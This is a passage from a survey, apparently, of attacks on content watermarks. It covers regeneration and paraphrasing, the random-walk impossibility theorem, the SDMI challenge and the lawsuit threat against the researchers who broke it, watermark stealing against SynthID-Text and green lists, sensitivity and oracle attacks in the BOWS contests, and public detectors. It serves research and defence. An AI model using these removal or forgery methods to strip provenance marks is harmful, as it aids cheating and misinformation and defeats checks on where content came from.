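Bulychev and colleagues tried a simpler attack, putting a second watermark on top of the first. Embedding a mark and removing one both involve much the same task, finding a small, invisible change that affects a detector. Their attacker has no key or detector, only the freely available programs that embed each mark. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the original detector still found the first mark after each attack, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

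| Scheme attacked | Regenerated once by a diffusion model | Regenerated once by a compression model | Regenerated four times | Second watermark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 8 | 31 | 3 | 3 |
| RoSteALS | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Stable Signature | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| StegaStamp | 98 | 100 | 90 | 22 |
| Tree-Ring | 96 | 98 | 93 | 28 |
| Video Seal | 26 | 93 | 11 | 5 |
| WAM | 35 | 1 | 27 | 86 |
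| ZoDiac | 98 | 99 | 86 | 46 |

For a fair comparison, Bulychev and colleagues limited the regeneration attacks to about the same loss of quality as the second watermark caused, although four rounds of regeneration exceeded it even at the lowest setting. Stronger regeneration would remove more marks but damage the pictures more visibly. Four of the eight schemes remained detectable in at least 86 per cent of pictures after each kind of regeneration. The second watermark reduced detection to below 50 per cent for three of those four.

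RoSteALS remained detectable throughout, but the second watermark left only 75 per cent of RoSteALS's payload bits correct, too few for its error correction to repair. Such a mark could still show that a picture came from AI, but could no longer identify the model. The attacker's mark is usually readable afterwards, which can also confuse ownership disputes.

An attacker who does not know which scheme marked a picture can often find out. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 pictures for each of eight schemes, and it correctly identified the scheme, or that there was none, in 95.3 per cent of new pictures from the same collection and 87.8 per cent from another. It labelled about a third of the unmarked pictures in the second collection as marked, but an attacker who tries to remove a nonexistent mark loses only a little picture quality. SynthID was not one of the eight schemes.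 The attacker needs the right program for embedding marks, so the attack would be harder to use against a developer that keeps its program private.

*The Orthogonal Vulnerabilities of Generative AI Watermarks* (Yu and Wei, 2026), a small study by two high-school students, suggests that different marks fail for different reasons. It tested RivaGAN, which marks finished pictures, and Tree-Ring, which marks the starting noise. Averaged over many strengths of attack, regeneration defeated RivaGAN in 67 per cent of cases and Tree-Ring in 18 per cent. Cropping defeated RivaGAN in 23 per cent and Tree-Ring in 43 per cent. Yu and Wei counted a removal as successful if the picture still showed roughly the same things, a much looser standard than looking the same.

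### Rewording a text

Paraphrasing removes watermarks from text, much as regeneration removes them from pictures. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that even a fairly weak model that doesn't watermark its output can do this, because the mark consists of word choices and the paraphrase replaces them.

How much rewriting this takes depends on the length of the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 200-token green-list passages scored about 8.4 on average. Because each token's colour depends on the one before it, the mark survives only where neighbouring pairs remain intact. If a paraphrase keeps half the pairs, the expected score falls to 4.2, just above the threshold of 4. A 1,000-token passage with the same share of green tokens starts at 18.8 and stays above the threshold until only about a fifth of its pairs remain.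 A paraphrase that copies many phrases can therefore leave a long text detectable.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) report in *Watermarks in the Sand* that earlier paraphrasing attacks often left some of the original wording intact or made the text worse. The researchers therefore looked for an attack that would work on any watermark.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the key and the detector are both secret.

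The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work has to preserve the quality of the original but not its meaning. For example, a student who wants to hide the use of AI needs an essay that earns the same grade, but it can make different points. Zhang and colleagues therefore score an output only on how well it responds to the prompt, from 0 to 1.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can measure this quality, for example by asking a language model to rate the response. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can turn any good response into any other. The attacker keeps each change that leaves the response at least as good as the original and discards the rest. Mathematicians call such a sequence of random steps a random walk.

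A simplified example shows how the walk loses the mark. Suppose a text has 100 places where either of two words would do equally well. An unmarked text would contain the word that the key favours in about 50 of these places, and a marked text contains it in 80, for a score of 6. At each step the attacker picks one of the 100 places at random and tosses a coin to choose the word. The attacker does not know which words the key favours, but on average each toss brings the count closer to 50. After *t* steps the expected score is

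6 × (1 − 1/100)^*t*.

It falls below 4 after 41 steps, to about 2.2 after 100 and to 0.8 after 200.

The general proof relies on the detector's low false positive rate. If a detector rarely reports a mark on unmarked content, it must treat most good responses as unmarked under any given key. After a long enough walk, the attacker's position no longer depends on the starting point, so it carries no information about the key. The detector then reports a mark no more often than its false positive rate. The number of steps needed is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *g*), where *g* measures how slowly the walk becomes independent of its starting point. This factor is 10 if *g* is 0.9 and 1,000 if *g* is 0.999.

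One objection is that some prompts have only one good response, so the walk cannot move to another. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a response cannot carry a watermark either, because the developer needs several good responses to choose from. They do not require every change to preserve quality, since the attacker can discard any that lower it.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious objection, which is that two good responses may have no path of good responses between them. *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would both be excellent answers to a prompt asking for a story, but most mixtures of the two would be incoherent. An attacker who rejects every drop in quality could get stuck near the original. Making larger changes or tolerating temporary drops might solve this, but the theorem does not show that either will work in practice.

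### Testing the theorem

Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on three text watermarks, using news passages written by Llama 2, a small open-weight model. A weaker language model replaced short stretches of text, while GPT-3.5 or another automatic judge checked the quality. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. All three were then below 1.645, the level that 5 per cent of unmarked texts would exceed. GPT-4 compared the results with the originals on a scale from −1 (original strongly preferred) to +1. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, which suggests only a small loss of quality. Zhang and colleagues also reported removing two image watermarks.

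Harel-Canada and colleagues got much weaker results when people checked the quality of the attacked texts. They marked 270 texts with three schemes and attacked them in seven ways, from replacing single words to repeatedly rewriting the whole document. On average the attacks removed 26.1 per cent of the marks. Volunteers then compared samples of the successful attacks with the originals and judged about 60 per cent of the attacked texts to be worse. Adjusting for this cut the average success rate to 10.5 per cent. The most successful attack, rewriting one sentence at a time against the SIR scheme, still removed 49 per cent of marks after this adjustment. Word replacement never succeeded against the Adaptive scheme.

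Part of the difference comes from the difficulty of judging quality. The best automatic judge in the study, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77.4 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both rejecting good texts and accepting bad ones. It was too expensive to use at every step, so the attacks relied on a cheaper judge that scored 69.8 per cent. Small errors add up when an attacker accepts hundreds of changes. This weakens the assumption that checking a text is easier than writing one, though better and cheaper models would help the attacker.

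Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that language models, given two possible originals, could always tell which one an attacked text came from, even after a walk of as many as 1,000 steps. The walks had therefore not gone as far as the proof requires, but the marks may still have been removed. In the simplified example above, the score drops below the threshold after 41 steps, when the attacker has revisited only about a third of the places and anybody could still recognise the text.

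The study's definition of success was also demanding. An attacked text counted as unmarked only if its score fell below a level that about 2 per cent of unmarked texts exceed. A university could not use a detector with so many false positives, and a threshold that produced fewer would let more attacked texts through. However, only ten volunteers checked the texts, at most 20 for each combination of scheme and attack. The study is good evidence that automatic attacks often damage a text, but its 10.5 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often a skilled person with a current model would succeed.

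### Who needs the attack

The attacker's model can be weaker than the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues used a much weaker model to make the changes, and the marked model itself can serve as the judge. The theorem is only interesting if the attacker's own model is weaker, because somebody with an equally good model that adds no mark can ask it for a new response instead of removing the mark.

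The attack can be slow. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested one method that paraphrases the whole document at each step, and it took 213 seconds per step, or almost six hours for 100 steps. That is a long time to spend on one homework essay, though a propagandist with a few important texts might accept it. A single paraphrase is much faster, so most people would try that first.

Zhang and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models improve. Better models can judge quality more accurately and in more kinds of media. They can also follow more complicated instructions, and each extra condition in a prompt leaves fewer good responses to hide a mark among.

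None of this rules out weak watermarks, and some of them come with proofs. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, studied marks in the starting noise of image generators. They found that an attacker can use the noise behind a marked picture to work out which small changes would move that noise out of the region the detector accepts. In some settings this attack needed 15 times less distortion than random noise did. They then added a secret transformation that hides the edge of the region, and proved that, under certain conditions, no attacker who changes the starting noise can do better than adding noise at random. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the proof covers only changes of a limited size, while Zhang and colleagues allow changes of any size as long as the result is equally good.

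A weak mark is still enough to catch a student who pastes in an answer unchanged or to help a developer filter its training data. Zhang and colleagues accept these uses and add that a weak mark can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient. Their theorem is about determined attackers, not about how many users will try to remove a mark.

### The rush of removal tools

New websites and free programs for removing the mark in Claude's text appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), which summarises a report by Bleeping Computer. Users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had given one project more than 4,500 stars, which are similar to bookmarks. Some of the tools were advertised as working on marks from OpenAI and Google as well.

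Many of the tools dealt only with metadata or hidden characters. These are easy to delete, but deleting them doesn't change Claude's choice of words, which carries the watermark. Guillaume Meyer, who developed one of the tools, admitted that the part meant to rewrite the text did not work yet.

A similar rush had followed OpenAI's release of its video generator Sora 2, which puts a visible logo on each video. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that offered to remove the logo within minutes. Customers could see whether the logo was gone, but people who try to remove an invisible mark need a detector to check the result, and Anthropic had not released one when the tools for Claude appeared. SC Media therefore described the tools' claims as unverified, and warned that the tools could pose a security risk to people who install them.

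## Learning the mark by comparing copies

An attacker who has learned a watermark's pattern can remove it and leave the rest of the file alone, while one who hasn't must disturb the whole file and accept some loss of quality. The quickest way to learn the pattern is to get the same content with and without the mark and subtract one copy from the other. In the spread-spectrum example, the picture's own brightness values hide the mark, but they are identical in both copies and cancel out, so a single pair is enough to recover the entire pattern.

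### The SDMI challenge

In September 2000 the music industry gave such pairs to the public through the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium that wanted to stop people from sharing copied music online. About 200 recording and technology companies paid $20,000 a year to take part, according to Salon's *Whatever happened to SDMI?* (2002). SDMI planned two phases, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. At first, portable players would accept both protected and unprotected music. Later, when the record labels were ready, a signal in new releases would prompt owners to upgrade their players' software.

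People who shared music online nearly always compressed it first, so an upgraded player would reject a marked song that compression had degraded. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues inferred that this scheme combined a robust mark with a fragile one that compression would damage. The player would refuse a song if it found the robust mark but not the fragile one.

From 15 September to 8 October 2000, SDMI invited anyone to attack six candidate technologies, four of which were watermarks. For each watermark, it supplied three two-minute clips: an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and a different song, also marked. Contestants had to make a version of the third clip that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They received no software or description of the methods, but could submit their attempts to an online oracle. SDMI offered a small cash prize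 to successful contestants who agreed never to discuss their findings. A team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, gave up the prize so it could publish its findings.

SDMI's oracle confirmed that the team had defeated all four marks:

| Mark | What gave it away | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pairs of very short echoes | Measuring how the mark had changed the first song and reversing that change in the second |
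| B | Narrow gaps in the sound near 2,800 and 3,500 Hz | Filling the gaps with random values |
| C | Short bursts near 1,350 Hz | Shifting the pitch by about a quarter tone, or filtering out that frequency |
| F | No visible clue | Stretching and squeezing time by up to 0.6 milliseconds |

The attack on F was a desynchronisation attack, like StirMark's on pictures, and did not depend on comparing copies. For the other three, the researchers used the unmarked copy to work out what to change.

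Mark A took the most work to understand. Subtracting one copy from the other revealed little, because the marking process also shifted the timing of the sound waves slightly. The researchers instead compared the strength of each frequency in the two copies, one fiftieth of a second at a time. Between 8,000 and 16,000 Hz, the ratio of the two strengths rose and fell in regular ripples. An echo produces such ripples because the delayed sound reinforces some frequencies and cancels others. A delay of one millisecond produces ripples 1,000 Hz apart, so the spacing gives the length of the delay.

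The researchers now knew enough to search for a patent, and they found one that described such a scheme. It was awarded to Aris, a company that had become part of Verance, a maker of audio watermarks. The patent added few details but suggested that the delays came from a fixed set. The researchers looked again and found six delays, from 0.5 to 1.75 milliseconds, in a sequence that seemed to repeat every 16 slices, or about a third of a second.

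This sequence appeared to be the key. If each slice can use any two of the six delays, or the same one twice, there are more than 10²¹ possible sequences, too many to guess. But the researchers could read most of the sequence from the first second of a song. The repetition helped them. The designers could not easily have avoided it, because a detector has to find the mark in any excerpt without knowing where the excerpt begins.

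Only the attacks on mark C are known to have passed SDMI's later listening test, and people disagreed about whether the other attacks had damaged the music too much. But the team had only three weeks and less information than a pirate would have had. A pirate could also have repaired the fragile mark after compressing a song, which the challenge's rules did not allow.

### The threat to sue

The researchers submitted their paper to the Information Hiding Workshop in Pittsburgh, whose reviewers recommended it for publication. On 9 April 2001, about two weeks before the workshop, Matthew Oppenheim of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) wrote to Felten on behalf of the SDMI Foundation. He urged Felten to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. He argued that publication would violate the agreement contestants had accepted online and could expose the team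 to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law against helping people get around copy protection. Oppenheim noted that Verance's mark, one of those in the challenge, was already in use on DVD-Audio discs.

On 26 April, Felten (2001) told the workshop that the team would not present its paper because the RIAA, SDMI and Verance had threatened to sue. He said they had threatened the authors, the organisers and the employers of both. The letter and an early draft of the paper were already online. The draft contained a prediction that the researchers later cut: "we believe no public watermark-based scheme intended to thwart copying will succeed".

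Felten's team then went to court with USENIX, an association that publishes computing research. EFF, the digital rights group that supported them, explains in *Felten v RIAA* that they wanted the court to affirm their right to publish and to strike down part of the DMCA. The industry responded by promising not to sue over a presentation at USENIX's security conference in August 2001, where Craver and colleagues published the paper. A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the case that November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the government had told the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying such technologies. The team decided not to appeal, so it never got an enforceable ruling. The RIAA's general counsel later called the letter a mistake.

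SDMI never chose a screening technology. At a meeting in Amsterdam in May 2001, its members could not agree on any combination of the candidates. The trade magazine TWICE reported that a decision required near-unanimity. The members planned to discuss the group's future in September but dropped that meeting, according to TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones A Reevaluation Of Its Future*. The Register's *Dead in the watermark, SDMI turns to chips, players?* reported 27 departing members and nine new ones.

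The broken watermarks were only part of the reason. SDMI's members judged the candidates on audio quality, efficiency and resistance to attack. Salon blamed the members' competing interests and the speed of the market, since tens of millions of people were already sharing MP3 files. SDMI reconfirmed Verance's mark as its standard for the first phase in the same month as the Amsterdam meeting, according to Stereophile's *Verance Reconfirmed as SDMI Standard*.

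### Robust marks that give away their keys

Felten later compared this kind of attack to the Rosetta Stone, which helped scholars read an unknown script because it carried the same text in one they knew. In Freedom to Tinker's *How Watermarks Fail*, he reports that his colleague Alex Halderman located the mark used by MediaMax, a copy-protection system on Sony CDs, by comparing marked and unmarked versions of a recording. An attacker can do almost as well with several copies that carry different marks, as in forensic tracing. Researchers have designed marks that should survive such comparisons, but Felten says the assumptions behind them rarely hold in practice.

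SDMI broke Kerckhoffs's rule by trying to keep its methods secret as well as its keys, although a public patent described one of the methods. Google followed the rule with SynthID-Text, publishing the method and releasing it as open-source software, as The Decoder reported in *google deepmind open sources ai text watermarking for gemini*. Publication also makes it easier for outsiders to find faults. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang proved that SynthID-Text's simplest score, a plain average over all tournament rounds, is vulnerable when the number of rounds increases. They report that an attack using this weakness completely breaks the mark.

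Keeping the key secret is hard because every marked file contains some information about it. In 2005 François Cayre, Caroline Fontaine and Teddy Furon used this leakage to distinguish a watermark's security from its robustness. They measured security by how many marked samples an attacker needs to work out the key.

In the spread-spectrum example, strengthening a mark to make it more robust can also make it easier to learn. Suppose a company adds the same pattern of +1s and −1s to many unrelated pictures whose pixel values have a spread of 20. If an attacker averages *N* of them, the pattern keeps its full strength, while the pictures partly cancel out and their spread falls to 20/√*N*. With 400 pictures, the spread is 1, equal to the mark's strength, and the attacker can correctly tell +1 from −1 at 84 per cent of the pixels. Subtracting the estimated pattern from a marked 256 by 256 picture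 lowers its detection score from 12.8 to about 4.1. With 1,600 pictures, the estimate is 98 per cent correct and the score drops to 0.6. If the company doubles the mark's strength, the attacker needs only a quarter as many pictures.

Felten considered a watermark safest when each file exists in only one version and the public has no device that can detect the mark. An AI service issues each output in only one version, but its outputs may all carry marks made with the same key, and anyone can request more outputs.

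### Estimating the rule behind a text watermark

People who use an AI service can get as much marked text as they like, but seldom the same text without the mark. They can still learn the marking rule by comparing token counts across large collections of marked and unmarked text, though not from a single sentence. In the green-list scheme, suppose that a certain token would follow a certain word 20 times in a large unmarked collection. If half the probability after that word belongs to green tokens, a bonus of *δ* = 2 raises the expected count to 35 if the token is green and lowers it to 5 if it is red.

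Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated this kind of estimate. They collected 30,000 answers from a marked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and compared them with answers from an unmarked model that did not need to be very similar. An attacker could also use the same service's answers from before it marked its text, and they note that large collections of such answers from ChatGPT and Claude were already available. They assumed an attacker who had no access to a detector but, in line with Kerckhoffs's rule, knew everything about the scheme except the key.

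Their main target was SelfHash, an improved green-list scheme that chooses each list using the three preceding tokens and the candidate token itself. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has a trillion combinations of three, so an attacker would see most of them rarely or never. But in SelfHash only one of the four tokens, together with the candidate, determines whether the candidate is green, so counts for single tokens and pairs are useful too. The attack's success levelled off at about 10,000 answers, a third of those the researchers had collected.

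An attacker who has estimated the rule can use it to forge marked text or to remove the mark. To remove it, Jovanović and colleagues had a paraphrasing program avoid the tokens that seemed to be green. They tested this on texts averaging over 1,000 tokens, with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The program removed SelfHash's mark while keeping the meaning in at most 3 per cent of texts on its own, and in 76 to 90 per cent with the estimated rule. Paraphrasing with ChatGPT, or five times with the original program, succeeded on at most 32 per cent in the same tests. An automatic measure judged whether the meaning had survived, so human readers might have rejected some of these texts.

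Designers can make the rule harder to learn by basing it on more of the preceding tokens, but then a paraphrase destroys more of the mark. One scheme in the study depended on all three preceding tokens at once. It was harder to imitate than SelfHash, but paraphrasing alone removed its mark in 71 to 92 per cent of the texts.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, tried a newer version of the attack on three schemes, including SynthID-Text. Their attacker had 10,000 marked texts from which to estimate the marking rule, and did not know how each scheme used the preceding tokens. When the attacker used the estimated rule to guide paraphrasing, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent caught only 1 to 4 per cent of the SynthID texts. But paraphrasing alone reduced detection to between 7 and 19 per cent, so most of the drop did not depend on learning the rule.

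Imitation is a better test of how much the attacker had learned. The same detector accepted 36 to 48 per cent of the imitations of a green-list mark, but only 4 to 13 per cent of the imitations of SynthID-Text. So the attacker learned much less about SynthID-Text from 10,000 samples. One reason may be the number of preceding tokens SynthID-Text uses, which was four in Google DeepMind's experiments. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied this number for green lists, an imitation scored higher than ordinary text 91 per cent of the time with one preceding token, but only 61 per cent with four, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Their attacker looked at only three preceding tokens in that test. An attacker that looked at more might learn more, but would probably need more samples.

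Attackers also need fewer samples than they used to. With the newer attack, 2,000 texts revealed as much about a green-list mark as 10,000 did with the method of Jovanović and colleagues. However, the bias added by the newer attack noticeably damaged the text. In both studies, the researchers attacked small open models they had marked themselves, so the figures are not success rates against Claude or Gemini.

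### Using more than one key

A developer can use several keys to limit what attackers learn about any one of them. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes choosing a key at random for each request and accepting a text as genuine only if it matches exactly one key. An attacker who learns from samples marked with different keys tends to produce text that matches several at once. In two sets of tests, forgery succeeded 75 and 67 per cent of the time against a single key, but at most 26 per cent against four.

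Jovanović and colleagues had reported that their forgeries worked even when a service used multiple keys. The later study may have reached a different result because of its exactly-one rule, since it found much less protection when the detector accepted a match with any key. The rule does not protect against removal, where the attacker wants the text to match no key.

Developers could also replace the key regularly, so that attackers have to start again. But old texts remain in circulation, so the detector has to test each text against every key that might have marked it. With 100 keys, the green-list threshold of 4 would give about 1 false positive in 300 texts instead of 1 in 30,000. Raising the threshold to 5 would restore the original rate, but a text would then have to be about 56 per cent longer to be detected. With only a few keys, the extra length needed would be small.

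### Averaging AI pictures

Some image watermarks can be learned by simple averaging, as in the spread-spectrum example. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) tested 12 methods and found that averaging exposed marks that add much the same pattern to every picture. Averaging worked even when the collection contained several different patterns, although the study still suggests multiple keys as a possible defence. It mainly recommends marks that adapt to each picture. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) supports this advice, finding that averaging worked well against two older neural marks, CIN and MBRS, which hardly depend on the picture, but failed against Video Seal, which adapts strongly.

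Some attacks that learn from marked pictures work even on marks without a fixed pattern. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) tested an attack by Müller and others that needs only one marked picture. The attack defeated four marks for diffusion models, including ZoDiac, even though ZoDiac had held up well against regeneration in tests by Bulychev and colleagues.

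The attack was in one sense too strong, because an attacked picture scored lower than an ordinary unmarked one in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. A detector that flagged unusually low scores as well as high ones might therefore catch many of these removals, at least until attackers adjusted their method.

In April 2026 a software developer called Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark. Weatherbed, in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, reported that the work took only 200 images from Gemini and ordinary signal processing, with no neural networks or inside access. The developer published the code and claimed that it could weaken the mark in Google's images or add it to other pictures. But he admitted that he could not delete the mark completely and had, at best, kept the decoder from detecting it. He called SynthID well engineered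 and thought it was meant to make misuse too much trouble for most people, not to be unbreakable.

Google replied that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", which leaves open whether the tool sometimes works. The developer's claim is plausible in principle, since 200 images could reveal a lot about any part of the mark that stays the same from picture to picture. But knowing part of the pattern may not be enough to defeat a decoder trained to read damaged marks. Weatherbed had not tried the tool and reported no success rate from either side, so the episode is weak evidence that anyone can reliably remove SynthID's mark.

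## Detectors that help an attacker

An attacker who has no unmarked copy for comparison can still learn a watermark's pattern by querying its detector. The detector's threshold is a boundary between the pictures it reports as marked and those it does not, and each answer shows which side one picture is on. With enough answers, an attacker can work out where the boundary runs and find a small change that moves a marked picture across it.

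### The sensitivity attack

Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described this approach, called the sensitivity attack, in the late 1990s. Linnartz and van Dijk studied it further in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images* (1998), drawing on earlier work by Ton Kalker. The attack is easiest to understand for a linear detector, such as the correlation detector in the spread-spectrum example.

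The attacker first damages the marked picture, for instance by fading it towards grey, until the detector only just reports the mark. This takes about a dozen queries if each one halves the remaining range. The attacker then brightens one pixel and queries the detector again. If the key assigns −1 to that pixel, the score falls below the threshold and the detector stops reporting the mark; otherwise it still reports it. Each query reveals the sign the key assigns to one pixel, so a 256 by 256 picture takes about 65,500 queries, or 36 hours at two seconds each. Guessing the pattern without a detector could take up to 2^65,536 attempts. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) gives a similar limit, *n* + 1 queries for a signal with *n* components, and also considers more complicated detectors.

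A rough estimate of the pattern is often enough, so an attacker can stop much earlier. The attacker can change all the pixels at random in each query and average the results, instead of testing pixels one by one. For the earlier example of a picture that scores 12.8, about 16,000 random queries at the boundary would identify 65 per cent of the signs correctly. If the attacker then changed every pixel by two brightness steps against its estimated sign, the score would fall to about 5.

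A detector that reports a numerical score gives away more than one that answers yes or no, which reveals at most one bit per query. The attacker no longer has to find the boundary, because any change in the score is informative. One query can also test several pixels at once. If the attacker changes eight pixels by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps, each of the 256 possible combinations of signs produces a different total. When the score is accurate to four decimal places, one answer reveals all eight signs, and about 8,200 queries reveal the whole pattern.

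Copy control would have put a detector in every customer's home. In October 2000 the Princeton-led team that had attacked SDMI's marks warned that pirates could use music players to check their work, according to The Register's *Uni team claims SDMI cracked, and ‘inherently vulnerable’*. If a player refused a song, the pirate would know the mark was still there. SDMI could switch off its online oracle when the challenge ended, but no company could have switched off players already in people's homes, and their owners could also have taken them apart to study the detector.

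### The first BOWS contest

Researchers tested oracle attacks in "Break Our Watermarking System" (BOWS), a contest run by ECRYPT, a European network of cryptology researchers. It opened on 15 December 2005 with three marked greyscale pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. Contestants had to remove the mark from all three while keeping each picture's PSNR, a measure of quality, above 30 decibels (dB). Changing every pixel by 8 brightness steps gives about 30 dB, and changes ten times smaller add 20 dB. The contestant with the highest average PSNR won.

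An online oracle told contestants in the BOWS contest whether the mark was still present. It initially accepted 40 queries a day from each internet address, according to *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (Westfeld, 2006). The organisers raised the limit to 5,000 in January and lowered it to 3,000 by the end of March. They kept the watermarking method secret for the first three months, then published it and let the contest run for another three.

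The oracle still detected the mark after Westfeld darkened the pictures until only four nearly black shades remained. Rotating a picture by about half a degree or less removed the mark but left the PSNR, the contest's quality score, below 30 dB. PSNR compares pixels position by position, so it falls sharply even for small shifts that people would hardly notice. The contest therefore favoured attacks that left every pixel in place.

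Scott Craver, who had also worked on the SDMI attack, won the first phase with two colleagues. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) describes how they worked out the design before trying to remove the mark. They damaged pictures so badly that the mark could survive only if it was hidden in a particular way, then sent them to the oracle. The oracle found the mark in one picture with a quality of just 4 dB, which suggested that the method divided pictures into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and altered certain wave patterns in each block. The team then identified the wave patterns the detector used by erasing them in groups. There were 12, which gave 49,152 values per picture.

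The detector was also sensitive to a few very large values. In one picture, the team removed the mark by amplifying only four of the 49,152 values. Craver and colleagues say that a person who knows common watermark designs can infer a watermark's design with dozens of queries to its detector, while their automated methods needed hundreds or thousands. They consider unusual resistance to one kind of damage a security weakness because it helps reveal the design.

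In *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007) compare this result with several others. They did not compete, because one of them was on the steering committee, but they attacked the same pictures using only public information. The table shows how many detector queries each attack used and how little it damaged the pictures.

| Attack | Detector queries | Quality after removal |
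|---|---|---|
| Craver and colleagues: infer the design, then amplify a few values | Dozens to infer the design | 39 dB on average |
| John Earl: sensitivity attack | Slightly over 1,500 | 35 to 38 dB |
| Westfeld: early stage of a sensitivity attack on one picture | About 2,500 | 49 dB |
| Westfeld: longer sensitivity attack | About 100,000 per picture | 57 to 61 dB |
| Comesaña and Pérez-González: guess the key | Almost none | 54 to 57 dB |
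| Comesaña and Pérez-González: sensitivity attack with their own detector | No limit | 56 to 58 dB |

Westfeld won the second phase. His best attacks left about 95 per cent of the pixels unchanged and altered none by more than four steps. But 1,500 queries were enough to meet the contest's standard comfortably, so most of the extra queries went towards image quality that few pirates would have needed.

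Comesaña and Pérez-González found the secret key in nine days on one shared computer. A version of the watermarking software was available online, and the organisers had chosen a short key. The two researchers tried one key after another until all three pictures produced the same hidden message, "BOWS*". They could then run the detector on their own computers as often as they liked. A much longer key would have prevented this attack, but not the attacks that used the oracle.

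A mark removed with the help of an oracle can become detectable again. A reviewer copied the attacked pictures from the PDF of Comesaña and Pérez-González's paper, and the detector found the mark. The researchers confirmed this for two of the three pictures. Their attack had moved the pictures only just past the detection boundary, and the copying apparently removed more of the attack's changes than of the mark. An attacker can avoid this by moving the pictures further past the boundary, which reduces their quality somewhat.

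### A randomised boundary

Designers can make the boundary irregular so that single answers from the detector mislead the attacker. Westfeld encountered something like this in the first contest. He tested 4,096 values and found 308 that removed the mark both when he raised them and when he lowered them, which could not happen with a simple linear detector. He suspected that the decoder had in effect randomised the boundary. He got round this by first removing the mark with a few very large changes, then spreading the damage over more values in smaller amounts.

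The second BOWS contest, which ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008 according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society, used a mark with such a defence. *Broken Arrows* explains that the mark's designers randomised the shape of the regions in which the detector reports a mark. They kept the false positive rate below 3 in a million and the quality of the marked pictures at 43 dB. The contest initially allowed 30 queries a day from each internet address, but the organisers lifted this limit in the second episode so that contestants could try sensitivity attacks. *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009) describes how to get round the defences.

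Randomisation therefore added work for attackers without solving the problem. Broken Arrows is still a useful comparison for newer marks. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) argues that researchers have rarely compared neural marks with older ones where robustness and security matter more than an extremely low false positive rate.

### Public detectors for AI marks

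The owner of a forensic tracing mark can keep the detector private and use it only when a file leaks. But a mark meant to tell the public where a picture came from is of little use unless the public can check it. When Google opened SynthID's detector to everyone in October 2026, it gave attackers the same access as journalists and teachers. The detector also reads the marks of Google's partners, so attackers can check files from several companies in one place.

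SynthID's designers had considered this kind of access. In *SynthID-Image*, published a year before the public launch, they wrote that their main aim was to make attacks by people who can only send queries "computationally infeasible at scale". They did not expect to stop a determined attacker who had the detector itself. They still tested SynthID against attackers who knew more than they expected real ones to know, since a defence that stops those attackers should also stop people who see only the answers to their queries.

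How much a text watermark detector helps an attacker depends heavily on what it outputs. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) compares attackers who have no detector with attackers who get a yes-or-no answer, a p-value (the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high) or a score for every token. It finds that publishing p-values is almost as risky as publishing all the token scores, because an attacker can estimate a token's score by comparing the p-values with and without that token.

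The green-list scheme shows why. A text with 120 green tokens in 200 has a p-value of about 0.0023. Removing its last token raises the p-value to about 0.0028 if that token was green and lowers it to 0.0018 if it was red. A detector with a z-score threshold of 4 would return "no" in all three cases. In the study, attackers learned from yes-or-no answers only when to stop changing a text, which still spared them unnecessary changes. Such answers may reveal more in some cases, since an attacker could in principle keep a text right at the threshold and test individual words there, as with pixels.

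### Surrogate detectors

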